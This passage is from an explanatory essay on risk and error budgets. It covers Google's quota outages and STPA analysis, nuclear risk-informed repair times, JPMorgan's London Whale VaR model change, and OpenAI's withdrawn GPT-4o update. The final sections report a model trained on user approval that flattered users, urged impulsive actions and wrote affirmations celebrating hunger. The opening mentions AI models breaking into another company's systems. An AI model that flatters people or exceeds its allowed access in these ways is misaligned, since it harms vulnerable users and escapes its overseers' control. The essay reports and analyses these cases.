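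OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and cited the technical and independent reports it has published. It has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. But being open after an attack doesn't answer the charge that a company should have prevented it.

The bigger risk to candor may be inside the companies. A subpoena can cover internal postmortems as well as public reports. If lawyers started asking engineers to write less down, or to discuss incidents only by phone, AI companies would have the silence Allspaw warned about, even if nobody had punished an engineer.

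A state could reduce that risk by adapting the arrangement for pilots, imposing lighter penalties for incidents that an AI company reports promptly and full penalties for those it hides. The pilots' program doesn't excuse accidents or crimes, and a similar rule for AI companies shouldn't excuse a break-in at another company. Under such a rule, California could still have sued over Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have had more reason to publish the dozens of smaller incidents, which other companies could have used to check their own tests.

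## Google's 2021 quota outage and error budgets of zero

Neither postmortems nor error budgets help much with a failure that should not happen even once. Treynor Sloss, who introduced error budgets at Google, made this point in a December 2024 article for the computing association USENIX, written with his colleague Tim Falzone.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that error budgets worked well for products that were largely "stateless" web services. A stateless service keeps no data between requests, so a user whose search fails can try again. But trying again doesn't undo a leak of private messages or bring back deleted photos, so Google now has "error budgets of zero" for some losses, including privacy breaches, data loss and violations of regulations.

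Google's first SRE book treated the contacts app's privacy leak as an exception that justified a shutdown. The 2024 article gives such losses as a reason to adopt a different method.

A team with an error budget of zero has nothing to monitor. The photo site's engineers can watch their 3,000 allowed failures being used up and react in time, but a count of privacy breaches stays at zero until the first breach, when it is too late to prevent it. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because a service that averages three serious leaks a decade still has about a 5% chance of going ten years without one.

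### The quota cut that waited for weeks

Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service can use. Many services need less than this limit, or quota, so a program called the quota rightsizer automatically lowers quotas that look too generous. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe how this led to an outage in 2021:

1. The rightsizer received a wrong figure for how much capacity a critical service was using.
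2. It calculated a new quota far below what the service was really using.
3. As a precaution, the system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene if the new quota was wrong.
4. The system never told anyone that the cut was coming.
5. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus appears to describe the same outage, though he doesn't name the system. He puts the delay at 30 days and adds that no engineer was monitoring the signs of the coming change, so the safeguard only postponed the outage.

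The story also closely resembles a well-known outage in December 2020, when Gmail, YouTube and other Google services failed for 47 minutes. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes the company's explanation. Google was moving its login service to a new quota system, but parts of the old system were still running and reported the service's usage as zero. When a grace period ended, automated systems cut the service's quota. Google's safety checks against unintended cuts didn't cover the case where one service's reported usage was zero.

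Falzone and Treynor Sloss may have the wrong year for this outage, or they may be describing a second one that happened in much the same way. A second outage would be more embarrassing, because Google would already have had a postmortem to learn from.

### Why another SLO would not have helped

While the cut was pending, the critical service still had all the capacity it needed, so the mistake used none of its error budget. A burn-rate alarm would have gone off only once requests began to fail. Even then, the service might have stayed within its budget. Google gives 99.9% as a possible quarterly target for its business products, which allows about 130 minutes of total outage in 90 days. A 47-minute outage would use 36% of that.

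If the rightsizer had had its own SLO, it would probably have met it, because it worked as its designers intended but used a wrong number. If the indicator had been the share of quota changes made correctly and on time, this cut would have counted as a success.

A better indicator would be the share of new quotas that were large enough. But if engineers calculated it from the same usage figure, it would contain the same mistake. Even if they used a correct figure from another source, one disastrous cut among 10,000 good ones would leave the rightsizer at 99.99%. That figure would be more useful for blocking the bad cut than for calculating a budget. Falzone and Treynor Sloss likewise found their solutions in other parts of the system, some of which had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer.

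### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Google took its new approach from Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT. In the early 2000s she developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents as failures to control a system rather than as chains of broken parts.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples of accidents in which every part worked as designed. In one, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries in Washington state, the ferries' motion set off the devices. Nobody could drive the cars off, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

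Falzone and Treynor Sloss also object that the start of a chain of events is arbitrary. The quota outage could have started when the cut took effect, when the usage figure went wrong, or when Google first automated quotas. If engineers blame the incorrect usage figure and just fix it, another incorrect figure can do the same damage.

Google uses two methods based on STAMP. It uses CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to examine past accidents and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for possible accidents in advance, often before anyone has written the software.

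### Analyzing the quota rightsizer

An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also needs a goal and a model of the process's current state.

The rightsizer's goal is to free unused capacity without leaving any service short, and its action is to lower a quota. It models how much capacity each service needs, using reported usage as feedback. In 2021 the feedback was wrong, so the model was wrong. The engineers responsible for the quotas formed a second loop above the rightsizer and could have stopped the cut, but they had no feedback about it.

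The team also looks for *hazard states*, conditions of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that follows another car too closely. The self-driving car's designers can't stop the driver in front from braking, but they can control the following distance. Google's system was in a hazard state for the weeks that the mistaken quota cut was pending. An alarm for that state would have given engineers weeks to respond, whereas an alarm for failed requests gives them minutes at best.

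Next, the team asks when each control action would be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action. In this table, the second example is what happened in 2021 and the others are hypothetical:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example for the rightsizer |
|---|---|
| A necessary action doesn't happen | It leaves a large quota with an abandoned service while other services run short |
| The action is wrong or inadequate | It cuts a quota below what the service needs |
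| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It cuts a shopping service's quota the day before a big sale |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | It keeps lowering a quota after the service has started to grow |

Each unsafe action gives the team a safety requirement, such as that the rightsizer must never cut a quota below what the service needs. The team then looks for ways the system could violate it. There are four kinds of scenario here as well:

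- The rightsizer itself behaves incorrectly. For example, it gets the right usage figures but ignores a weekly peak.
- The rightsizer gets wrong feedback or none, as in 2021.
- The quota system never receives an action that the rightsizer sent, such as the cancellation of a mistaken cut.
- The quota system behaves incorrectly, for example by applying a small cut twice.

When Google's analysts considered the feedback, they saw that the usage figure came from several data collectors and complicated calculations. Engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting quotas but had a weaker understanding of the usage figure it relied on. Google has found the same imbalance in other systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't make clear whether they analyzed the rightsizer before or after the outage, and the weakness would have been much easier to find afterward.

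### Seven flaws in a system nobody had built

Hindsight can't explain the results when a team analyzes software that doesn't exist yet. Theo Klein, an SRE who works on Google Maps, described such a case in Google's 2025 podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

His colleagues had designed a program that would receive lists of closed roads, compare each list with the previous one, and add any new closures to Google Maps. Suppose the second list includes a street closed for a parade, but the program fails to add it to the map. The third list includes the street too, so the program finds no difference between the lists and never tries again. Google Maps keeps sending drivers into the parade. The program needs feedback about which closures are actually on the map, because the map doesn't always match the last list.

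The first 90-minute session turned up three flaws, and the developers asked for another session. In the end, five engineers found seven flaws in about 27 hours of combined work. That included the repairs, which took little effort because the engineers only had to rewrite the design document.

In *STPA for Software Systems*, presented at SREcon in October 2025, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso compared this with the months of work they thought the flaws would have required if nobody had found them until the program was in use. Unlike the hours, which were measured, the months are an estimate of something that didn't happen.

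Google's broader results have the same weakness. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA has found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, with each analysis taking engineer-weeks of work. Klein (2025) says in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that STPA has prevented major incidents. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026) report in *STPA for Software Workshop* that Google had applied STPA and CAST to dozens of internal systems by March 2026. These are all Google's own claims, mostly from people who promote the method, and they don't show how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage.

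Google has also used CAST on major incidents for about three years. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) compares a CAST analysis of wrong data on Google Maps with the original postmortem. According to Barroso, the postmortem focused on the immediate chain of events, while the CAST analysis revealed deeper causes in how the organization worked.

Google had another serious outage in June 2025, six months after the article. A policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the software that checks quotas for Google's cloud services, according to the company's report (quoted in Willison, 2025). An important quota system therefore still had a serious hazard more than four years after the 2020 outage. This doesn't show that STPA failed, because Google may never have analyzed that software with it.

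### Tests and criticism from outside Google

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports less favorable results from comparing STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis works backward from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part could fail. On the experiment's measure of effectiveness, people who used STPA did 12% better than those who used FMEA, but took an average of 22 minutes longer. They did 21% better than those who used fault trees, but took an average of 28 minutes longer.

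The claim that STPA finds everything is also doubtful. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that STPA and FMEA focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes. The results may also depend on who does the analysis. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that analysts can draw the control structure of the same system differently, and the rest of the method builds on that drawing.

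The engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity likes STPA but thinks it treats people too much like software, and he doesn't see how it would account for workarounds or pressure to finish on time. He also doubts that any group of engineers could draw all the control loops in a system that changes every day, and he worries that repairs will introduce new hazards.

At a workshop in 2020, he asked Leveson and Thomas whether a system designed with STPA had ever had an accident. They didn't know of one, which worried him. He was right to worry, because they also said the method wasn't perfect, and without known failures it is hard to tell where its weaknesses are.

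In Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis*, a blogger with no inside knowledge tried the method on a large outage at Amazon. The software that tells customers' computers where to find DynamoDB, an Amazon database, had deleted the set of addresses in use. The blogger worked through each action mechanically and identified this deletion as unsafe. That is encouraging, but he had reconstructed the system from Amazon's account of the outage and looked only at the parts involved, so hindsight still helped him.

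Teaching the method has been harder than Google hoped. Holthaus reports that only about half the people who signed up for the first three-day workshop came, and most people who attended a workshop didn't go on to analyze their own systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google has adopted STAMP, but Google's web page on STAMP says the company is "exploring" it.

### What a removed hazard is worth

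STPA lets engineers show their prevention work before anything has failed. Klein can present the original design, the flaw and the repair. At SREcon, he and his colleagues showed a picture of Google Maps with the words "This incident never happened".

A little evidence suggests that executives notice. Google's *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a set of slides about a program that selects AI training courses for staff, lists "maximized executive support" among the results of using STPA. But this is one team describing its own success, and the team's job wasn't to prevent outages.

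The number of hazards an engineer removes is a poor measure of what she achieved. One engineer might remove 40 hazards that would each have delayed a report by a minute, while another removes one that would have deleted users' photos. An engineer could also raise her count by splitting one hazard into five.

To compare hazards properly, a promotion committee would again have to estimate losses that never happened. Klein says accurate probabilities are very hard to get without many samples. His team instead ranks scenarios by how many ways they could happen and, more importantly, by how much they would cost to prevent. This ranking helps in choosing repairs, but a committee can't use it to measure how much harm a repair prevented.

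Judgments of importance can also reflect one group's interests. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a cancer treatment, analysts prioritized scenarios by their interest to one hospital department, and acknowledged that the ranking was subjective. Klein and colleagues plot possible repairs by effort and impact, and label those with high effort and low impact "thankless tasks". Colleagues who think a disaster unlikely could put an engineer's months of work to prevent it in that category, even if she is right about the risk.

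Google could get better evidence from its archive of postmortems by giving analysts the designs of old systems, without telling them which outages followed, and checking how many of the failure scenarios they predicted later came true. If five in 100 did, an engineer who removed 100 similar hazards could reasonably claim to have prevented about five outages. This would work best for common failures. Serious privacy breaches are presumably too rare for Google to estimate their frequency this way.

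Falzone and Treynor Sloss also describe no equivalent of the launch freeze when a hazard is found. Google makes some quick fixes and puts larger repairs through its normal planning process. The larger repairs presumably compete with new features there, so an SRE may have to argue for them.

Jeffrey Snover, a senior Google engineer who appeared on the podcast with Klein, says MIT's version of STPA requires engineers to address every hazard, as they would for a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier. He thinks commercial software needs a looser version. Klein's team usually stops about 20% of the way through an analysis because it has already found so much to fix, and it looks for repairs that take little work and remove most of the problems.

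That is a sensible use of engineers' time, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of losses that must never occur. A team that leaves 80% of the analysis undone, or skips an expensive repair, is accepting some chance of a privacy breach. Even if its error budget for breaches is zero, that budget doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

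## Two risk limits outside software: nuclear maintenance and JPMorgan's trading

US nuclear regulators specify how much risk is acceptable. A plant's operators can't wait for accidents to use up a budget, so they estimate how much a repair adds to the chance of an accident and shut the reactor down if the total reaches a fixed limit. This is a *risk budget*, a limit on estimated risk rather than counted failures. Banks limit their traders in a similar way. At JPMorgan Chase in 2012, traders exceeded such a limit and kept trading, and the bank lost about $6 billion.

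### Repairs on a running reactor

A reactor has spares for most of its safety equipment, such as two diesel generators in case outside power fails. Its license lists the equipment that has to work and how long the reactor may run when part of it doesn't. In a typical case, the operators have seven days to repair one of two redundant systems, and must shut the reactor down if they need longer. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue for every day it is shut down.

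These fixed periods come from experience and engineering judgment. They are crude because operators get the same seven days whether everything else at the plant is working or several other machines are also out of service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, therefore lets plants apply to calculate a longer period, called a *risk-informed completion time*, based on the condition of the whole plant.

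The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving these applications, sets out the rules. They come from NEI 06-09, a guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. EPRI, the industry's research institute, had revised an earlier version after NRC reviews and two pilot applications. The NRC's staff accepted NEI 06-09 in May 2007, with conditions.

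So the industry wrote the method to get more time. That isn't necessarily bad for safety, because shutting down a reactor carries its own risk, and a calculation can account for combinations of faults that the fixed periods ignore. But a lot depends on how the NRC checks the calculation.

### How a plant calculates the added risk

The main quantity is *core damage frequency*, the estimated number of times per year that a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged. A frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year means one such accident, on average, for every 10,000 years that a reactor runs.

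Nobody can measure this directly at a single plant, so engineers estimate it from smaller events that happen more often. They start with something that could lead to an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and draw an *event tree*, which branches according to whether each safety system works. For each system, they work out which combinations of broken parts would make it fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence of events.

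Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year, and that in a fifth of those cases nobody restores it in time. The core is then damaged unless a diesel generator works. Each generator fails 5% of the time:

| | Both generators in service | One generator under repair |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of outside power per year | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance that nobody restores power in time | 20% | 20% |
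| Chance that no generator works | 0.4% | 5% |
| Core damage frequency per year | 32 in a million | 400 in a million |

If the generators failed independently, both would fail 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). The table uses 0.4% because a single cause, such as contaminated fuel, can stop both. While one generator is under repair, the core damage frequency rises by 368 in a million per year. A real plant's model adds up many sequences like this one, including some that start with fires or floods.

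### Ten days to the limit

If a repair raises the core damage frequency by 3.65 in 10,000 per year, each day of the repair adds one in a million to the probability of core damage. NEI 06-09 limits the total added probability to one in 100,000, as the NRC confirms, so the plant's operators have ten days for the repair instead of seven. A second limit, of one in a million, applies to the added probability of a large early release of radiation.

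The calculated time is capped at 30 days. A repair that added a tenth as much risk would take 100 days to reach the risk limit, but the operators would still have only 30. They also can't use the calculation if two redundant systems are both out of service, however small the estimated risk. These restrictions help if the model is wrong.

The plant has to act well before the deadline. Once the added risk exceeds a tenth of the limit, or the operators expect it to, they must take measures to reduce it, such as postponing other maintenance or speeding up the repair. In this example, the risk passes that threshold after one day. The threshold has much the same purpose as the burn-rate alarms that Google's SREs use, except that no failure has to happen first.

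The deadline also moves when the plant's condition changes. Suppose a second machine breaks after six days and doubles the added risk to two in a million per day. By then the plant has used six of its ten millionths, so the remaining four last two more days, and the deadline moves from day ten to day eight. The operators have at most 12 hours to recalculate after an unexpected fault.

In the NRC's example, if time runs out, the operators must have the reactor shut down within six hours and cold within 36. Unlike a Google product manager with a "silver bullet", a plant manager can't grant an extension for an important customer.

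A plant could still take on too much risk by using the full allowance repeatedly. NEI 06-09 therefore requires a periodic check that all the extensions together add less than one in 100,000 per year to the core damage frequency. A single full ten-day extension each year would reach that limit. The plant's total core damage frequency must also stay below one in 10,000 per year.

The program can only add to the time allowed by the operators' license. If the calculation gives five days and the license allows seven, they can still take all seven, though they would have to manage the risk under other rules.

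The calculation also lets people who prevent accidents show what they achieved. A mechanic who gets the generator back in four days instead of ten lowers the chance of a core damage accident by six in a million. That is 60% of the budget, and her manager can look it up without waiting for an accident. The analyst who calculates the extra time can also show a result, because three more days of running are worth nearly $3 million. Managers who are careless about rewards might notice the analyst's contribution first, because it shows up as revenue. Neither the template nor the guideline's limits deal with pay or promotion.

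### How far to trust the numbers

Although the accident is rare, the estimates have a basis in data, since pumps and generators fail often enough for plants to have decades of records. AI companies lack such records for the worst harms their models might cause. Each plant has to use its own operating experience, have outside reviewers check its model against an engineering standard, and retest the software after every update. The NRC reviews the results and can compare them with its own risk models of all operating US plants.

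The weaker parts are those with little data, particularly human error. In a letter about a safety violation at one plant, the NRC estimated the chance that operators would fail to restore cooling to a shut-down reactor and then also fail to replace the water that boiled away. The resulting core damage frequency was around once in a million years. The most influential input was a rule in the NRC's own guidance that analysts may not assume the probability of a combination of human errors is below one in a million. The result therefore depended mostly on a convention rather than on evidence about how often operators make those mistakes.

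The NRC argues that model errors usually matter less for completion times, because they affect the estimates with and without the repair in similar ways. That is true when the model leaves out a kind of accident unrelated to the generators, because the omission cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other. But if the plant loses outside power twice as often as its engineers assumed, both figures in the table double, and so does the difference between them. The operators would then think they had ten days when the true risk justified only five.

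David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued more broadly in 2000 that plants' risk studies assumed away too many problems. They assumed, for example, that plants met their safety requirements and had no design errors, although plants reported such problems every year. The NRC itself warns, in its report on a large study of one site, that it simplified some technical aspects or did not fully address them because of limits on time, resources and information about the plant.

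The accident record is also a reason for some caution. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years, and five had suffered severe core damage since 1979: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 years of reactor operation, more than three times the ceiling of one in 10,000. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones and US plants made many changes after Three Mile Island. But Fukushima also showed that risk analysts had missed something by usually modeling one reactor at a time, since a single tsunami led to core damage in three.

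No US power reactor has had such an accident since 1979, but a clean record is weak evidence, as it is for Google's privacy breaches. American reactors have accumulated roughly 4,600 reactor-years of operation since then. Even if the true rate were one accident per 2,900 reactor-years, there would have been about a 20% chance of having none.

Plants can follow the program, the NRC can check that they do, and the deadline is clear. But nobody has shown that the added risk is below one in 100,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

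The NRC has intervened before. In November 2016 it suspended approval of an earlier version of the industry's template for joining the program, because its staff had found problems while reviewing plants' applications. The industry had to negotiate a revised version, which it submitted in 2018.

### JPMorgan's limit on losses

Banks face an easier estimation problem because prices move every day. Many use *value at risk* (VaR), the loss a portfolio should not exceed on a given share of days. JPMorgan used 95%, so a portfolio with a VaR of $95 million should lose less than that on 19 trading days out of 20.

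One common way to calculate VaR is to work out how much today's portfolio would have gained or lost with the price changes from each of the past 260 trading days, or about a year. The 13th-worst result is the VaR, because only 5% of the days were that bad or worse. The figure doesn't show how bad the worst days could be. It also depends on the coming days resembling the past year, and on the bank being able to sell what it owns at roughly the current price.

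The losses came from JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. A few of its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. One trader, Bruno Iksil, made such large trades that people at other firms called him the "London Whale".

In December 2011, senior management told the office to shrink this portfolio because new banking rules would soon require the bank to hold more capital against it. According to Zeissler, Ikeda and Metrick (2014), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale A*, the traders were also supposed to keep the cost low. Selling a large position quickly is expensive because the seller has to accept worse and worse prices. The traders instead added new positions meant to offset the old ones. By the end of March 2012, the portfolio had a net size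 of $157 billion, about three times its size at the start of the year.

### A new model in the middle of a breach

The VaR limit gave early warning of the problem. In January 2012, the investment office exceeded its own limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

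The breach was escalated to Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, as it was supposed to be, and he approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The bank's managers also knew that the investment office had been developing a new VaR model, which staff expected to cut the office's measured risk by 44%.

The bank approved the new model at the end of January. For January 27, the old model put the office's VaR at $132 million, and the new one put it at $66 million. The office was now comfortably within its limit without having sold anything, and the traders then made the portfolio much bigger.

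JPMorgan's management task force later found that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with someone copying data from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a price by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If the cost of insuring a debt rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated the change as 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%.

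This error halves every price change. The task force thought it had probably lowered the VaR, but could not tell by how much or when somebody had introduced it. The error may not fully explain why the VaR halved, because the new model differed from the old one in other ways too, and staff had expected a large reduction from the start.

The people involved also had a respectable argument for the change. They believed that the old model overstated the portfolio's risk, and a bank should replace a bad model when it has a better one. GitLab had a good reason to relax its speed limit, and the NRC had good reasons to let plants replace their fixed repair times. JPMorgan's change was troubling because the office that wanted to take more risk had built the new model, and the bank's reviewers approved it while that office was over its limit. The reviewers also knew that the model still depended on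 manual work.

In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and corrected the investment office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

### More than 330 breaches

The other risk measures gave much clearer warnings than VaR. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. One limit capped how much the portfolio could gain or lose if the cost of insuring debts changed slightly. The traders exceeded it by more than 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in April. Managers mostly responded by raising limits or discussing whether the measure was out of date.

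Another measure estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year under bad conditions. In early 2012 the estimate was $6.3 billion, which turned out to be close to the actual loss. The investment office's senior risk officer called the figure "garbage". He may have had technical objections, since the measure was new and an earlier result had been far lower. But the office had accepted a flawed new model that halved its estimated risk, and it was much less willing to believe one that gave an alarming answer.

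Ina Drew, who ran the investment office, ordered the traders to stop trading on March 23. The order did not work like a launch freeze or a reactor shutdown, because the bank still owned the positions. They were too large to sell quickly, and other firms had noticed them and could trade against the bank. On April 10 alone the portfolio lost about $400 million, around six times the new model's typical VaR. Losses reached at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

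The traders could also influence how large their daily losses looked. Many credit derivatives have no single market price, so the traders estimated the value of their own positions. The bank later lost confidence in those estimates and cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from July of that year, describes the investment office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems as "poor". JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, reports that the bank replaced the office's senior managers and took back as much pay as it could from the people most directly involved. It also reports that the board cut Dimon's pay from $23 million to $11.5 million. American and British regulators later fined the bank $920 million.

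JPMorgan still made a record profit of $21.3 billion in 2012, so it could absorb the loss. This is part of why a bank, unlike a nuclear plant, can survive loose enforcement of this kind of limit.

### Who controlled the measurement

It would be easy to conclude that the nuclear limit works because outsiders measure the risk, but they don't. A plant's own staff run the model and calculate how long they may keep the reactor on, and the plant earns more if the answer is longer. They even have some discretion in the calculation. A broken pump that no longer meets its formal requirements may still move some water, for instance, and the rules let the plant count that. The differences are in who can change the method and what happens at the limit:

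| | Nuclear repairs | JPMorgan's investment office, early 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Who calculated the risk | The plant's staff | The bank's staff, using a model the office had developed |
| Who approved a new method | The NRC, in advance | A review group inside the bank |
| Who could raise the limit | The NRC | The bank's senior managers |
| What happened at the limit | The operators had to shut the reactor down | Managers received a notice and could allow more risk |
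| Who could order a stop | The plant's operators or the NRC | The head of the office or her superiors |

JPMorgan had a separate group to review models, so on paper the traders couldn't change their own measurement. But the reviewers worked for the same bank and knew that a profitable office was waiting for the result. The Senate subcommittee found that routine reports to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large US banks, had disclosed the breach and the new model, but the agency did not follow up. An outside reviewer is only useful if it must approve a change before the change takes effect, as the NRC must when a plant wants to use an unapproved method.

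The comparison is a little unfair to banks. Traders need to react to markets within hours, and if a regulator had to approve every model change, banks would probably end up using older, worse models. Banks can also check VaR against actual losses. If a portfolio loses more than its 95% VaR on 30 days in a year, instead of the expected 13 or so, something is wrong with the model. Nuclear plants have no comparable test for core damage. Strict control of the method matters more for them because nobody would learn from experience that a convenient change was wrong.

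A bank could get much of the benefit with a simpler rule. Whenever staff propose a new model, the bank would run it alongside the old one for a few months and use the higher risk estimate until someone outside the trading office had explained the difference. Under that rule, the investment office's estimated risk would have stayed at $132 million in January 2012, well over its limit. Real improvements would take effect a few months late, but that seems a minor drawback for a team already over its risk limit.

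The rule alone wouldn't have been enough, because Dimon could still have raised the limit. JPMorgan's board later addressed part of this problem by deciding that its risk committee should approve hiring or firing the chief risk officer, and should get more systematic reports on new models and on how managers responded to breached limits. Directors who had seen January's breach and the new model in the same report would have had good reason to ask whether the traders had actually reduced their risk.

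## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update and budgets for model behavior

At JPMorgan, a flawed model made a risky portfolio look safer than it was. OpenAI had a different measurement problem in April 2025, when its tests did not cover the behavior that went wrong in a ChatGPT update. The update had done well in those tests and with trial users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release. Some of its testers had sensed a problem before the launch, but they had no measurement to weigh against the good results.

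### An update that users liked

The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

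Part of the cause was a change in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers to prompts in several ways and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, such as to the model's memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from earlier that week, gives a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

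OpenAI reviewed its updates in four ways before launch:

- It ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, covering areas such as math, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- It ran safety tests, which could block a launch. These mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, and none of them tracked sycophancy.
- Experts inside the company spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
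- A small number of ordinary users tried the update and seemed to like it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the experts' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

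### Whether the testers lost to the numbers

By OpenAI's own account, a concern without a number did lose to favorable numbers. But the testers had other disadvantages too.

The favorable numbers from user trials were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the things it measures in these trials, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model trained to earn approval should do well on measures of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people.

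The testers might have been overruled even if they had had a sycophancy score. In 2025 OpenAI already measured hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block launches. It might have used a sycophancy score the same way. The testers needed both a score and a rule for when that score would block a launch.

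The warning also looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about most updates, a rule that any doubt blocks a launch would have blocked most of them.

An error budget built on the existing tests wouldn't have helped, because almost none of it would have been used by launch day. A budget for sycophancy might have helped, but someone would have had to think of it first. OpenAI came fairly close, since it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

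If OpenAI had listened to the testers, their warning would have delayed an update that users liked, and they would have had no evidence that the delay was justified. The problems after launch showed that they were right, and OpenAI then recorded their warning in its second account. Willison (2025), a programmer who had criticized the first account as thin, compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

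### What became of OpenAI's promises

In that second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

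OpenAI has kept at least some of this. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, includes results on hallucination, deception and emotional reliance. OpenAI also introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which come before any internal use of Astra. But these were part of its response to the Hugging Face break-in and to Astra's hacking ability, so they don't show that a personality problem would now stop a launch. OpenAI gives no failure rate for mental health or alignment at which it would have withheld the model.

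The promise about testers' impressions is the hardest for outsiders to check, because if a tester's unease stopped a launch, the public would probably never hear about it.

### Whether flattery is a safety problem

A company that wants a budget for bad replies first has to decide which replies are bad. Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, a technical lead on the safety team for Google's Gemini models, discusses this problem in *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, an episode of Google's SRE podcast. He used to work on search ranking, where the line between safety and quality was fairly clear. He calls the definition of safety "squishy" for chatbots, because a conversation can go anywhere. He asks whether sycophancy is a safety issue or a quality issue, and leaves the question open.

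In April 2025, a failed safety test could block a launch at OpenAI, while doubts about a model's personality were one consideration among several. Whoever classified flattery as a matter of personality therefore also decided, perhaps without noticing, that it wouldn't stop a release.

Some failures are easy to define. Parker Barnes, a product manager who works with Ferreira, gives the example of instructions for building a bomb. Other failures depend on who is asking. Ferreira points out that a hospital may want detailed answers about medical procedures that Google wouldn't want to show a child, so a grader who sees only the reply can't always tell whether it is a failure.

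Sycophancy can also build up gradually. If a user says he wants to quit his job, praising his courage might be kind, but it is dangerous if he is in a mental health crisis and the model has encouraged every impulsive plan he has mentioned for two weeks. A grader who reads one reply at a time might approve all of them. Barnes says that even people who look into the logs struggle with this, because the context can stretch across several sessions.

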